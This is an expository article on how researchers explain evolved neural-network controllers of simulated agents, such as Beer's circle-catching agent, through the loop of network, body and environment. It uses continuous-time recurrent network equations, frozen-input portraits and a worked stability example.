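# Explaining evolved agents through the loop of network, body and environment

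## Evolved agents and the tools used to explain them

An evolved agent is a simulated creature or robot whose controller comes from a search by selection and mutation. The controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into motor commands, and no engineer specifies how. Since the early 1990s, researchers in robotics and cognitive science have evolved agents that walk, steer by chemical gradients, catch falling objects and hold something in memory, and have then analyzed the successful ones to see how they work. Many of these controllers are tiny. Some have only two neurons between sensors and motors, and researchers can read every number in them. Yet the isolated network, studied without its body and surroundings, often did not explain what the agent did. Researchers came to look for the explanation in the closed loop, in which the network's outputs change the world and so its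 later inputs.

### Origins

The idea goes back to cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of feedback and control in animals and machines. *Neurodynamics in the Sensorimotor Loop* (Pasemann, 2017) traces it to W. Ross Ashby and Heinz von Foerster, two early cyberneticists. Ashby treated an organism and its environment as one system, whose state at any moment determines what happens next. One of his examples was a bird chasing a butterfly. The butterfly sees the bird's movements and changes its wingbeat. The wingbeat pushes on the air and moves the butterfly, which changes where the bird must fly to catch it. A perfect description of the butterfly's nervous system alone would not be enough to predict where the butterfly will fly.

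Randall Beer, of Case Western Reserve University and later Indiana University, built a research programme on this view. Gallagher and Beer, in *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents Integrating Vision, Locomotion*, list chemotaxis (steering by the concentration of a chemical), walking and learning among the behaviours it had produced earlier. The programme then moved to what Beer called minimally cognitive behaviour, the simplest behaviour that would interest a cognitive scientist. Beer (2002), in *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, considers a behaviour interesting in this sense if it is sophisticated and does not depend only on what the agent senses at that instant. The test cases were telling objects apart, short-term memory and selective attention.

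Beer argued for studying simulated agents because no living system yet allowed an experimenter to study nervous system, body and environment all at once, as a simulation does. Frictionless planes don't exist, but physicists learned a good deal about real slopes from them. Beer proposed to study "frictionless brains" in the same spirit, using complete agents in which every part is present but simplified.

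The analogy is limited because physicists know how to add friction back into their calculations, while nobody has a comparable rule for getting from a two-neuron agent to a brain. Fitzpatrick's *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, a paper for an MIT course that rebuilt one of Beer's agents, raises the danger that such work is "a computationally expensive form of navel gazing" and sets out to argue against it. Analysing a single agent can prove that something is possible, for instance that one small network can do two different jobs without a signal indicating which one to do, but no toy model can establish how often animals or larger networks do the same.

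### How a controller evolves

In *Explorations in Evolutionary Robotics*, Cliff, Harvey and Husbands (1993) gave a practical reason for evolving controllers instead of designing them. The parts of a robot's controller interact both directly and through the environment, since one part's action changes what another part senses. The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of parts, so they expected design by hand to become prohibitively difficult as the behaviour grew more complex.

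Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, started each run with 100 lists of random numbers. Each list holds every adjustable quantity in one agent, such as the strengths of its connections and the time constants of its neurons. A controller with two interneurons (the neurons between sensors and motors) needs 32 numbers. A program builds an agent from each list, puts it through a set of trials and gives it a score. In a trial where the agent should catch a circle, the score is one minus the scaled horizontal distance between agent and circle when the circle arrives. In a trial where it should avoid a line, the score is the scaled distance itself. The objects start from different positions to the left and right, so an agent cannot do well with one fixed movement.

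The search keeps the best 4 per cent of the lists, and copies of them with small random changes make up the next population. For this task, the process repeats for 1,000 generations. The result depends heavily on luck, so Candadai and Izquierdo ran the search 100 times. Their best two-interneuron agent for this task scored 98.5 per cent.

That procedure does not specify how to do the task. Cliff and colleagues counted this as a merit because it keeps the designer's prejudices about method out of the result. In their own simulations, controllers that relied on vision evolved even though the score did not measure whether the robot used its eyes. The drawback is that nobody chose the parts of a successful controller for a purpose, so there is no design document to explain what they are for.

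Beer evolved an agent that caught circles and avoided diamonds, and speculated that it told smooth objects from pointy ones. Every agent that Fitzpatrick evolved for the same task used width to tell them apart. The circles were 30 units across, and the diamonds, with sides of 30, were 42.4 units from corner to corner. In a test of one of these agents, Fitzpatrick enlarged a circle to 42.4 units across, and the agent avoided it.

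Looking inside the network was of limited help. The activity of all five interneurons correlated with the object's width, which is unsurprising because every sensor feeds every interneuron and every interneuron feeds all the others. Fitzpatrick had all the weights and could rerun any trial exactly, but this complete description of the agent does not show which feature of the object matters, when it matters, or what the agent would have done if something had been different. An explanation has to include this information and leave out the many numbers that make no difference.

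### The standard agent

Much of the work uses variants of one agent, which Beer introduced in 1996. Its body is a circle 30 units across at the bottom of a flat, empty world, which is 400 units wide and 275 high in Fitzpatrick's version. The agent can move only left and right. Objects fall towards it from above, and its task is to meet some of them and avoid others.

The agent's eye consists of seven straight rays that fan out upwards from the body. In Candadai and Izquierdo's version, the fan covers 30 degrees and each ray is 265 units long. When an object crosses a ray, that ray's sensory neuron receives an input that is larger the nearer the object is. The sensory neurons feed the interneurons, which connect to one another in both directions, and the interneurons feed two motor neurons. One motor neuron pushes the body left and the other pushes it right, so the difference between their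 outputs moves the agent.

Details vary between studies, which matters when comparing results. The motors set the agent's acceleration in Candadai and Izquierdo's version, but its velocity in *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters* (2017). The 2017 study also controlled the same body with neurons that fire in discrete pulses and shortened the rays to 220 units. In *May We Have Your Attention*, the agent has nine rays and must catch two objects in turn.

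In all the versions, the agent has poor vision and a body that can move. Its seven rays give a crude picture of an object, and it gets a better one by moving so that the rays sweep across the object. Fitzpatrick's agents first approached an object of either shape and only then stayed or fled. A movement therefore changes the agent's distance from the object and also determines what its sensors detect next.

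### The equation of the network

The controller in most of these agents is a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN: a network with feedback connections whose neuron states change smoothly according to differential equations. For neuron number $i$ the equation is

$$\tau_i \frac{dy_i}{dt} = -y_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma(y_j + \theta_j) + I_i, \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

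Here $y_i$ is the neuron's state, a single number that modellers most often interpret as the average firing rate of a nerve cell. The term $dy_i/dt$ is the rate at which that state changes. The larger the time constant $\tau_i$, the more slowly the state changes. The term $-y_i$ is a leak, which makes the state decay towards zero when nothing else acts on the neuron.

The sum adds the inputs from all $N$ neurons of the network, including neuron $i$ itself. Each neuron $j$ has a bias $\theta_j$, which shifts the level at which it switches on. The function $\sigma$ converts the neuron's state plus its bias into an output between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). The weight $w_{ji}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. The term $I_i$ is the input from outside the network, which in the standard agent is the weighted signals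 from the seven rays. Some versions multiply the state plus bias by a gain to make the switch from off to on steeper.

*The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (Beer, 2021) calls CTRNNs arguably the simplest continuous-time models that capture both the feedback and the nonlinearity of nervous systems. With enough neurons, a CTRNN can also approximate any smooth pattern of change, so choosing CTRNNs does little to restrict what a search might find.

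### The vocabulary, from a single neuron

The example of one neuron that excites itself is enough to introduce nearly every term needed to analyze these agents. The neuron has a self-weight of 8, a bias of −4, a time constant of 1 and, for now, no input.

The state of a network is the list of its neurons' current values, and its state space is the set of all its possible states. For one neuron, the state is a single number and the state space is a line, while for two neurons the state space is a plane.

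At most points on the line, the leak and the self-excitation are out of balance and the state moves. They balance only at 0.17, 4 and 7.83. The balance at 0.17 and 7.83 is stable, since a small push in either direction dies away. These two resting states are attractors. An attractor is a state, or a cycle of states, to which a system returns from nearby and which it never leaves unless something disturbs it. A single neuron of this kind can only come to rest, but two can cycle forever. The balance at 4 is unstable, since a small push in either direction grows. Any start below 4 leads to 0.17 and any start above 4 leads to 7.83, so these two parts of the line are the basins of attraction of the two resting states. A path towards an attractor, such as from 3 to 0.17, is a transient.

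We can redraw the map with the input held at a different value. Each such map is a frozen-input portrait, which shows where the network would go from each state if its present input never changed. As the fixed input rises from zero, the lower resting state and the balance point move towards each other until they meet and vanish at an input of about 1.07. Above that value only the high resting state remains, and below about −1.07 only the low one does. A change like this in the number or type of attractors is called a bifurcation. Beer showed that a single neuron can have two resting states only if its self-weight exceeds 4, so a neuron with a self-weight of 3 has one resting state whatever the input.

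If the input changes slowly, the portraits explain everything this neuron does. When the neuron starts at the low rest state and the input gradually rises, it stays low until the input passes 1.07, then climbs to the high state. If the input then returns to zero, the neuron stays high because the high state is still an attractor at zero input, so the neuron retains a memory of the earlier input. Describing a network as a series of portraits, each with the input held fixed, is called the quasistatic approximation.

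Inputs that change quickly have a different effect. Suppose the neuron starts again at the low rest and the input switches straight to 2. The portrait for that input has one attractor, near 9.98, and the neuron moves towards it. If the input switches off after two time constants, the neuron has reached only 2.6, which is in the lower basin for zero input, so it sinks back to 0.17. If the input stays on for four time constants, the neuron has passed 4 and continues up to 7.83. Both cases involve the same two portraits with the same attractors, and in neither does the neuron reach the attractor near 9.98. The outcomes differ because the neuron was at a different point along the transient when the input stopped.

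Pasemann builds the theory in the same order, first treating sensor inputs as fixed parameters and then letting them vary. Pasemann points out that realistic inputs often change before the network can settle. The resulting sequences of states cross many phase portraits, may not settle in any of them, and in general are not paths of any one dynamical system with constant input.

### Two claims that can come apart

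Writers on evolved agents often make two claims together, though the claims need separate evidence. Beer makes both within a few sentences in *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*.

The loop claim is that the unit of explanation for an agent's behaviour is the whole system of network, body and environment, which Beer had described in 1995 with a pair of coupled equations. Beer wrote that the circle-catching agent's network alone "does not 'know' the difference between circles and diamonds". The philosopher Andy Clark commented on this passage in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*. He agreed that the three parts need a common framework but doubted that they deserve equal treatment. A child playing the same catching game may know at once that a move was wrong and still be unable to stop it. Clark suspected that an account that treats every influence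 equally would lose the difference between what the child judged and what the child did.

Work by Candadai and Izquierdo supports explaining evolved agents through the loop of network, body and environment. They evolved an agent with two interneurons that could both catch circles and balance a pole. During one stretch of each task, the activity of its interneurons and motor neurons was practically identical, even though the agent was tracking a circle along its outermost ray in one task and keeping a pole near the middle of its view in the other. You could not tell from a recording of the neurons during that stretch which task the agent was doing. However, the match covered only part of each task, and the agent was the best of 100 runs, so the result shows that such a match is possible but not how common it is.

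The transient claim is that the paths a network's activity takes under changing input often explain behavior better than the attractors the network would have in isolation. *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* notes that evolved CTRNNs often have a single attractor and still behave richly, because the agent's contact with the world keeps changing the dynamics around that attractor. Candadai and Izquierdo's agent is an example, since every phase portrait they drew with the input held fixed had exactly one resting state.

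That finding supports the transient claim less than it appears to, because a single attractor can move as the input changes, and a quick network could follow it closely throughout. The quasistatic approximation would then work well, and transients would add little. To support the transient claim, a researcher has to show that the network lags far enough behind its moving attractor to change what the agent does.

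The loop claim can be true of an agent when the transient claim is false, and vice versa. If a network settles almost instantly, its attractors account for every motor command, given the input. But the input depends on where the agent has just moved, so nobody can predict the agent's path without considering the body and the world. The loop claim holds for such an agent, but the transient claim does not. The reverse is true of the single neuron that received two pulses. Its final state depended on an unfinished transient, but its input came from a switch that it could not affect, so there was no loop.

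## The mathematics of a network coupled to a world

To describe an agent whose outputs change its own inputs, we need equations for the world as well as the network, and a way to connect the two sets.

### Two systems that set each other's parameters

Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, modelled the agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems. A dynamical system is a list of quantities together with a law that gives the rate at which each of them changes. In symbols,

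$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}_A}{dt} = A(\mathbf{x}_A;\, S(\mathbf{x}_E)), \qquad \frac{d\mathbf{x}_E}{dt} = E(\mathbf{x}_E;\, M(\mathbf{x}_A))$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_A$ is the state of the agent, $\mathbf{x}_E$ is the state of the environment, and $A$ and $E$ are their laws. The sensor function $S$ turns the environment's state into sensor readings, and the motor function $M$ turns the agent's state into effects on the environment. The semicolons separate each system's state from its parameters. Parameters affect how the state changes, but the system's own law does not govern them. Each system sets the other's parameters, the environment through $S$ and the agent through $M$.

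For the agent that catches circles, $S$ computes how near the object is along each of the seven rays, and $M$ computes a push from the difference between the two motor neurons. Both functions lose information, because many positions of an object produce the same seven readings and many network states produce the same push.

The body can be grouped with either the network or the environment. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013), in *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies*, treat this division as a convention, provided that the analyst applies it consistently. Grouping the body with the environment helps show what the network contributes, so "world" below means the two together.

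Beer used the framework to build and then analyze a walking controller for a legged agent. Beer also used it to define an agent's fit to its environment. An agent fits if the path of the coupled system satisfies some constraint, for example that a walker never falls over. Fit is therefore a property of the agent and environment together, so a network that satisfies the constraint in one environment may violate it in another.

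### Fixed laws for the whole, changing laws for the parts

Mathematicians call a system autonomous if its present state alone determines how it will change. This sense of the word is unrelated to autonomy in robots. In a nonautonomous system, the law governing the change varies with time.

A network with one neuron might obey $dy/dt = -y + x$, where $x$ is its input. At $y = 2$, the state falls if $x$ is 1 and rises if $x$ is 3. An observer who records only $y$ will see the same state followed by opposite movements, as if the law had changed. If $x$ has its own equation, which depends only on $x$ and $y$, an observer who records both will find one law that never changes, so the pair is autonomous even though neither variable is autonomous alone.

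This difference is visible in recordings. In a smooth autonomous system, two different paths never cross, because each state can be followed by only one future. A plot of a network's state during behaviour can cross itself many times. If the path continues differently after returning to the same point, that is a sign that something outside the plot affects what happens next.

The coupled system has fixed laws only if its equations include everything that affects it, as they usually do in a simulation. Pasemann doubts that a physical environment is in general a well-defined process, since things happen in it that have nothing to do with the agent. For example, a robot and the busy corridor it is in form a nonautonomous system unless the equations also include the people walking past.

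Working with the whole coupled system also has a practical advantage, because the standard definitions of attractors and basins apply to autonomous systems. *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"*, a 2020 survey, suggests that relating an agent's internal dynamics to models of its environment may have to wait for a better theory of nonautonomous systems.

### Attractors that belong to neither part

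An attractor of the coupled system is a state or cycle of the network and world together, and neither needs to have a similar attractor on its own. Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013), in *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, evolved a very small example. Two simulated agents with circular bodies each emit a constant sound, and they score well by staying close together. The agents began with three neurons each. Froese and colleagues twice removed a neuron from each agent and evolved the agents further, which left one neuron per agent. The agents still found each other by spiralling towards the louder sound and colliding.

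A lone neuron with constant input can only come to rest. To cycle, its state would have to pass back through the same values in the opposite direction, but a fixed law allows only one direction at each value. When Froese and colleagues isolated one of these neurons, it quickly came to rest. When its agent was paired with the other, its activity oscillated without exactly repeating. They measured the largest Lyapunov exponent, which is the average rate at which two nearly identical states move apart (if positive) or together (if negative). It was −0.414 for the isolated neuron and 0.091 for the same neuron in the pair, a sign of mild chaos. When they switched off collisions between the agents' bodies, the agents slid on top of each other and both neurons came to rest.

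An oscillating external input can also make a single neuron oscillate, but no part of this model produces an oscillation for the others to follow. Froese and colleagues examined one evolved solution and did not search systematically for others, so they could not say how typical it is.

*The sensorimotor loop as a dynamical system* (Sándor, Jahn and colleagues, 2015) gives a second example, a simulated robot made of a barrel with a weight that slides along a rod inside it. One neuron takes the weight's position as input and sets the position towards which a damped spring pulls the weight. The neuron's threshold adapts, so under constant input its output always returns to one half.

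At one setting of the neuron's gain, with the barrel held at a fixed angle, the weight comes to rest whenever the adaptation rate is below about 0.05. A barrel that is free to move and already rolling can keep rolling at rates as low as 0.018. Between these two rates, the barrel's rolling keeps the neuron driving the weight, which in turn keeps the barrel rolling. The motion dies out if an experimenter clamps either the threshold or the barrel's movement.

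At a rate of 0.25, the same robot has three stable motions. It can stay in place while the weight oscillates, roll with one oscillation per turn, or roll with three. Its starting conditions determine which it does, so the neuron's settings alone would not be enough to predict the behaviour.

### The quasistatic approximation

Coupled equations are often too complicated to solve or even to picture. Researchers therefore split the system at the sensors and study the network one input at a time. The quasistatic approximation has three steps:

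1. Draw the network's frozen-input portrait for one value of the input.
2. Repeat this for other values, noting where attractors move, appear or vanish.
3. Let the input vary again, and assume that at every moment the network sits at the attractor for its current input. If there are several attractors, the network's history determines which one.

The first two steps are exact because they describe what the network would do under constant input. The third step is reliable only if the network settles much faster than its input changes.

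The portraits remain useful even when the network is slower than that. At any instant, the current portrait correctly gives the direction and speed of the network's movement. The network may not end up where that portrait leads, because another portrait replaces it before the network gets there. A researcher can therefore follow a network through a sequence of portraits without assuming that it ever reaches an attractor.

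### A worked example

Two equations are enough to show the approximation succeeding and failing:

$$T\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + x, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = cx - 5y$$

The first equation describes the network, whose output $y$ moves towards its input $x$, more slowly when the time constant $T$ is larger. The second describes the world. Without the network's correction, the term $-5y$, a world with positive $c$ amplifies any deviation of $x$ from zero, much as a leaning pole leans further.

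If we freeze $x$, $y$ settles at $x$, whatever the value of $T$. The quasistatic approximation therefore replaces $y$ with $x$ in the world's equation, which becomes $dx/dt = (c-5)x$. For $c = 1.5$ this is $-3.5x$, so the approximation predicts that $x$ shrinks smoothly to zero, regardless of the time constant.

To find out what the loop really does, we keep both equations and eliminate $y$. The world's equation gives $y = (cx - dx/dt)/5$. Putting this into the network's equation and collecting terms gives

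$$T\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + (1 - cT)\frac{dx}{dt} + (5 - c)x = 0$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with $T$ as the mass, $5 - c$ as the stiffness and $1 - cT$ as the friction. The swings die away if the friction is positive and grow if it is negative.

The solutions grow or shrink as $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ satisfies $T\lambda^2 + (1-cT)\lambda + (5-c) = 0$. The two values of $\lambda$ are the eigenvalues of the loop. The real part of each eigenvalue gives the rate of growth, or of decay if negative, and the imaginary part gives the speed of oscillation. The table shows three cases, each starting from $x = 1$ and $y = 0$.

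| $T$ | $c$ | Frozen-input prediction | Eigenvalues of the loop | Successive turning points of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | shrinks to zero | −4.25 ± 4.12i | 1.03, −0.04, 0.002 |
| 1 | 1.5 | shrinks to zero | 0.25 ± 1.85i | 1.32, −2.01, 3.08 |
| 1 | 0.5 | shrinks to zero | −0.25 ± 2.11i | 1.03, −0.71, 0.49 |

The prediction is right in the first row and wrong in the second, although the two networks have identical attractors for every input. The slower network fails because its output lags behind $x$. In the second row, $x$ returns to zero after about 1.17 time units, but $y$ is still 0.60 then, so the correction continues and pushes $x$ well past zero. The same thing then happens in reverse, with a larger swing.

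For the loop to settle, both the friction and the stiffness must be positive. The stiffness is positive if $c$ is less than 5, which means that the correction is stronger than the world's amplification. The friction is positive if $cT$ is less than 1. For $c$ between 0 and 5, the loop is therefore stable exactly when

$$T < \frac{1}{c}$$

With $c = 1.5$ the limit is about 0.67, and with $c = 0.5$ it is 2. If $c$ is zero or negative, the world does not amplify deviations, and no amount of lag in this network can destabilize it. If $c$ is above 5, even an instantaneous network cannot stabilize it.

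In this condition, the sign of the friction depends only on the product of one quantity from the network and one from the world. We therefore can't tell from $T$ alone whether the network is too slow. A time constant of 1, for example, is harmless in the world of the third row but ruinous in the world of the second.

The first two rows differ only in how fast the network approaches its attractor, so they isolate the effect of the transient. In the third row, the network is as slow as in the second. The approximation correctly predicts that $x$ ends at zero, but it gets nearly everything about the path wrong. It predicts a quick, smooth decline, whereas $x$ oscillates and its amplitude falls by about half in each cycle. Predicting the right outcome is therefore weak evidence that a network stayed close to its attractors.

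Neither equation oscillates on its own. With $x$ fixed, $y$ goes straight to its resting value, and with $y$ fixed at zero, $x$ grows steadily. The oscillation appears in the eigenvalues of the coupled system. The distinction also matters when a network learns in a closed loop. *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (2025) tracks the eigenvalues of the coupled system because those of the network alone do not reveal the stages of learning.

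Because the example is linear, its swings can only die away, grow without limit or, exactly at $T = 1/c$, keep whatever size they started with. A nonlinear system can settle into a cycle of its own. Pak, Le Thien and Agostino (2025), in *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System*, analyzed an earlier model of a child on a swing, by Thorniley and Husbands. Two of its equations describe the swing and three describe the child, who pumps by changing the distance of their weight from the pivot. The child's nervous system is a single quantity $u$, which obeys

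$$\frac{du}{dt} = \phi\,(A\tanh(\rho v) - u)$$

where $v$ is the speed at which that distance changes, and $\phi$ and $\rho$ are constants. This is again a lag. If $v$ is frozen, $u$ moves to the single value $A\tanh(\rho v)$, however large the strength of the coupling, $A$, may be.

The whole system is much more varied. At low $A$ the swing comes to rest. As $A$ increases, the resting state loses its stability and a regular back-and-forth cycle replaces it (a Hopf bifurcation). At still higher values the cycle undergoes a series of period doublings and becomes chaotic, with the swing looping over the top. The neural equation under frozen input has one attractor throughout, so none of these bifurcations appears in the frozen-input portraits.

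### Meta-transients

Pasemann uses the term meta-transient for the path of a network whose input changes about as fast as its own state. In Pasemann's notation, which moves in discrete steps,

$$a(t+1) = f_{\rho(t)}(a(t))$$

where $a(t)$ is the network's state, $\rho(t)$ stands for the current sensor input and $f_{\rho}$ is the network's law under that input. If $\rho$ stays the same, the network applies one law again and again and produces an ordinary transient. If $\rho$ changes, each step follows a different law, possibly towards a different attractor. The growing swing in the worked example is a continuous version, in which $y$ always moves towards the present value of $x$ while $x$ itself keeps moving.

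Pasemann also groups inputs by the portraits they produce. Two inputs belong to the same group if the portrait of one can be stretched into the portrait of the other without any attractor appearing or disappearing. Pasemann expects the agent's behaviour not to change dramatically while the input stays within one group. That is reasonable when the network settles quickly, but the worked example is an exception. Every value of $x$ there gives the same kind of portrait, with one resting state, so the input never leaves its group. Yet changing $c$ from 0.5 to 1.5 turns a loop that settles into one that swings ever wider.

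A meta-transient may also have no effect on behaviour. In one of Pasemann's examples, a wheeled robot avoids obstacles using a controller with eight neurons between sensors and motors, only two of which connect to the motors. Two others go through a chaotic meta-transient while the robot turns. They end in a cycle of two states after a full turn to the right and four states after a full turn to the left. This activity does not influence the robot's movements, so it does not support the transient claim, though Pasemann suggests that a controller could use it as a memory for later decisions.

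### Four kinds of sensorimotor regularity

Meta-transients describe the loop from the network's side. Buhrmann and colleagues looked instead at how sensor readings and motor commands vary together. They wanted to clarify O'Regan and Noë's theory of perception, in which perceiving depends on skilful use of the regular ways that sensations change with movement. Buhrmann and colleagues argued that writers had used the theory's central term, "sensorimotor contingency", for four different things. They illustrated all four with the example of a person squeezing a sponge.

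The *sensorimotor environment* is the set of relations between motor commands and sensor readings that the body and its surroundings permit. To find it, the analyst opens the loop, lets the motor command take any value and records what the sensors would register. For example, closing the fingers on a sponge raises the pressure on the skin, regardless of who does it or why. These relations are the same for all agents with the same body and surroundings.

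The *sensorimotor habitat* is the set of paths that an agent can take once its network is part of the loop again. Suppose a person squeezes until the resistance reaches some level, lets go until the pressure is low and then squeezes again. The sensorimotor environment allows this rhythm, but nobody could deduce the rhythm from that environment. Buhrmann and colleagues compare the environment to a room, whose walls limit what a person can do without determining whether the person meditates or exercises.

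A *sensorimotor coordination* is a reliable pattern within the habitat that helps with a task. For example, the person can tell soft sponges from hard ones by how far the fingers travel before they turn back. The pattern can be an attractor or a transient that occurs reliably.

A *sensorimotor strategy* is a way of organizing such coordinations that an agent uses because it is better by some standard, such as speed or accuracy. Squeezing a sponge repeatedly gives a more reliable estimate of its softness, but a worker with thousands to sort may prefer to squeeze each one once.

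Buhrmann and colleagues applied the first three to an evolved agent that moves along a ring with a single distance sensor. It has to approach narrow bumps and avoid wide ones. The bumps vary in height, so no single reading distinguishes narrow from wide. The rate at which the reading changes feeds one interneuron, which connects to itself and to one motor neuron.

The sensorimotor environment of this agent is a map of the input it would receive at each position and velocity. Buhrmann and colleagues predicted from the map's symmetry that an agent with its motor signal reversed would still tell the bumps apart but would scan a narrow one from the other side, and the agent behaved as predicted. The map does not explain why the agent stays at narrow bumps and leaves wide ones.

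In frozen-input portraits, which show the network's dynamics with its input held fixed, the agent's attractors correspond to two velocities, about 0.6 in one direction and 0.2 in the other. For some inputs both attractors exist, and none corresponds to standing still. Either attractor alone would drive the agent away from a bump. The agent nevertheless stays near the peak of a narrow bump, because its movement changes its input before the network settles, and the new input leads towards the other velocity. The agent is "always on a transient", and its back-and-forth scanning is a stable cycle of agent and environment together. The approach to a wide bump begins the same way, but it does not carry the agent as far through the first region of the map. The network then settles into one of the two attractors, and the agent moves away.

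This is good evidence that the attractors do not explain the scanning without the loop. It is less clear how much depends on the exact size of the network's lag. One could test that by changing the time constants without moving the attractors, as in the first two rows of the table.

The four kinds also differ in what an analyst has to know. An analyst can determine the sensorimotor environment from equations for the body and surroundings, but needs the network's equations as well to determine the habitat. To identify a coordination or a strategy, the analyst also has to specify a task or a standard, neither of which appears in the equations of motion.

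### What the mathematics cannot show

In a simulation, the network's equations, the world's equations and the starting state determine everything that happens. The theory can therefore show that the network alone may be insufficient to explain a behaviour, but it can never show that the network is irrelevant. In the worked example, changing $T$ from 0.1 to 1 in the same world stopped the loop from settling.

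"The network alone" can also mean either a list of the network's attractors for each input or its full equation. The list leaves out how fast the network approaches the attractors. The full equation includes this and determines the response to any sequence of inputs from a given starting state, but it does not determine which sequence will actually occur. When the attractors fail to predict a behaviour, the full equation may still contain everything the network contributes to it.

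The argument does not always require a complete model of the world. Suppose we know only that $c$ is constant and no greater than 1.5. Any network with $T$ below 0.67 will then bring $x$ to rest. How much we need to know about the world depends on the question and on how close the loop is to a boundary such as $T = 1/c$. For an evolved agent with a nonlinear network and a moving body, researchers rarely have a formula for that boundary and have to find it by analyzing the agent's parts.

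## Dissection of an agent that catches circles and avoids diamonds

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyzes one evolved agent in detail. The agent, a version of the standard one, has to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Its network has 14 neurons: seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons. Its weights, biases and time constants stay fixed during and between trials, so the agent does not learn.

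As an object falls, the agent always scans by moving repeatedly from side to side before it settles either under the object or away from it. The search produced this scanning unexpectedly, and the reason for it is hard to see from the equations, so Beer set out to explain it.

### Sixteen equations

Zednik (2011), in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation*, sets out the whole model. Fourteen of its equations describe the neurons and have the CTRNN form given earlier. The other two describe the agent's horizontal position relative to the object, $x$, and the object's height, $y$:

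$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 5\,[\sigma(s_{13}+\theta_{13}) - \sigma(s_{14}+\theta_{14})], \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -3$$

Here $s_{13}$ and $s_{14}$ are the states of the two motor neurons. Their outputs lie between 0 and 1, so the agent always moves sideways at less than 5 units per time unit. The object falls at 3 units per time unit, so a fall from a height of 275 would take about 92 time units.

The object's shape enters the model only through the sensory inputs, which depend on $x$, $y$ and a shape parameter $\alpha$. If a circle in one place and a diamond in another gave the same seven readings, the network would respond to them identically.

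Because $y$ falls steadily throughout a trial, the coupled system can neither come to rest nor return to an earlier state, so every trial is one long transient. This would be true of any agent facing falling objects, even one whose network settled instantly, so it is not evidence for the transient claim.

### What the choice depends on, and when it becomes final

Beer counted a decision as made only when the agent was irreversibly committed to one response. Clark notes that by this criterion the agent did not decide until very shortly before it acted, but objects to the criterion because people can make a firm decision and later change it.

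Fitzpatrick examined the same question in an agent evolved independently to Beer's 1996 specification. Its network had the same numbers of neurons as Beer's, and its left and right halves were mirror images. Fitzpatrick was answering questions from Beer's 1996 paper, not reanalyzing the 2003 agent.

Fitzpatrick swapped the object's shape in mid-fall. The agent responded to the new shape only if the swap came early. After a late swap, it carried on as if nothing had changed, even with the object in full view. The agent was sensitive to shape only from roughly step 50 to step 100 of a trial of about 300 steps. After that, it still used its sensors to move towards or away from the object, but the object's shape no longer affected which it did.

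This agent distinguished the objects by width. Fitzpatrick tested it with circles and diamonds of many widths up to 60 units. It approached objects about 20 to 30 units wide and avoided the rest, including those narrower than 20. It approached a diamond shrunk to a width of 30 just as it did a circle. The ordinary circle's width was near the upper edge of this range. The search had used only the two ordinary widths, so the agent's response to very narrow objects had never affected its fitness.

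### The paths of the whole system

Beer first analyzed the coupled system. Its state consists of 16 numbers, too many to draw, so Beer plotted three: the object's height, the agent's horizontal position relative to it, and the output of interneuron 9. Clark points out that these describe the environment, the body and the network respectively, and that Beer treats them all alike in the plot.

This kind of plot can show where the paths for circles and diamonds separate, but it leaves out 13 of the 16 dimensions, so two paths that seem to meet may be far apart in the others. It also does not explain why the paths separate. To explain that, Beer split the system into two parts and asked how each affects the other. The network turns the object's relative position into movement, and the equations for $x$ and $y$ turn that movement into a new relative position.

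### How the agent would move if the object stayed put

To describe the network's role, Beer held the input constant for each relative position of agent and object and worked out the horizontal velocity the agent would settle to. This gives a map for each shape, called a steady-state velocity field. In some regions of the map the agent settles to a velocity towards the object, in others to one away from it, and in a third kind to either, depending on the network's earlier state.

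Beer then drew the agent's actual paths on top of these maps. The agent's velocity does not match the map at every point along the path, because the network does not always settle before its input changes. When the agent enters a region where the settled velocity is in the opposite direction, it sometimes reverses and sometimes passes straight through. It reverses only if it stays in the region long enough for its velocity to get close to the settled one. Scanning is a particular sequence of these reversals and overshoots.

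A simplified calculation shows how much the delay can matter. Let us replace the whole network with a single lag, so that the agent's velocity $v$ approaches the settled velocity $V$ according to

$$\tau\frac{dv}{dt} = V - v$$

Suppose the agent enters a region at speed $u$, and the settled velocity there is equally fast in the opposite direction, so $V = -u$. Then

$$v(t) = -u + 2u\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

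The agent stops and turns when $v = 0$, at $t = \tau\ln 2$, or about $0.69\tau$. By then it has travelled $(1-\ln 2)\,u\tau$, or about $0.31u\tau$, into the region.

At a speed of 3, the agent travels 0.9 units before turning if its time constant is 1, and 4.6 units if it is 5. A region 3 units wide would therefore turn the first agent back but not the second, although the map is the same for both. The region must also extend far enough vertically, because the second agent needs about 3.5 time units to turn, during which the object falls 10.4 units.

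The distance depends on the product of speed and time constant, so doubling either one has the same effect on it. This fits Zednik's prediction that a faster agent would overshoot more often. (A footnote in Zednik's paper reverses the effect of the time constant. In the model's equations, a larger one makes the network slower.)

The settled velocities still strongly affect whether the agent catches or avoids an object. When changes to the model shrank a central region of the map, the agent avoided objects more often, whether or not it should have. It caught objects more often when changes enlarged this region at the expense of the surrounding regions, where the settled velocity is away from the object. These results are stronger evidence than a resemblance between maps and paths, because the agent's choices changed when the map was changed.

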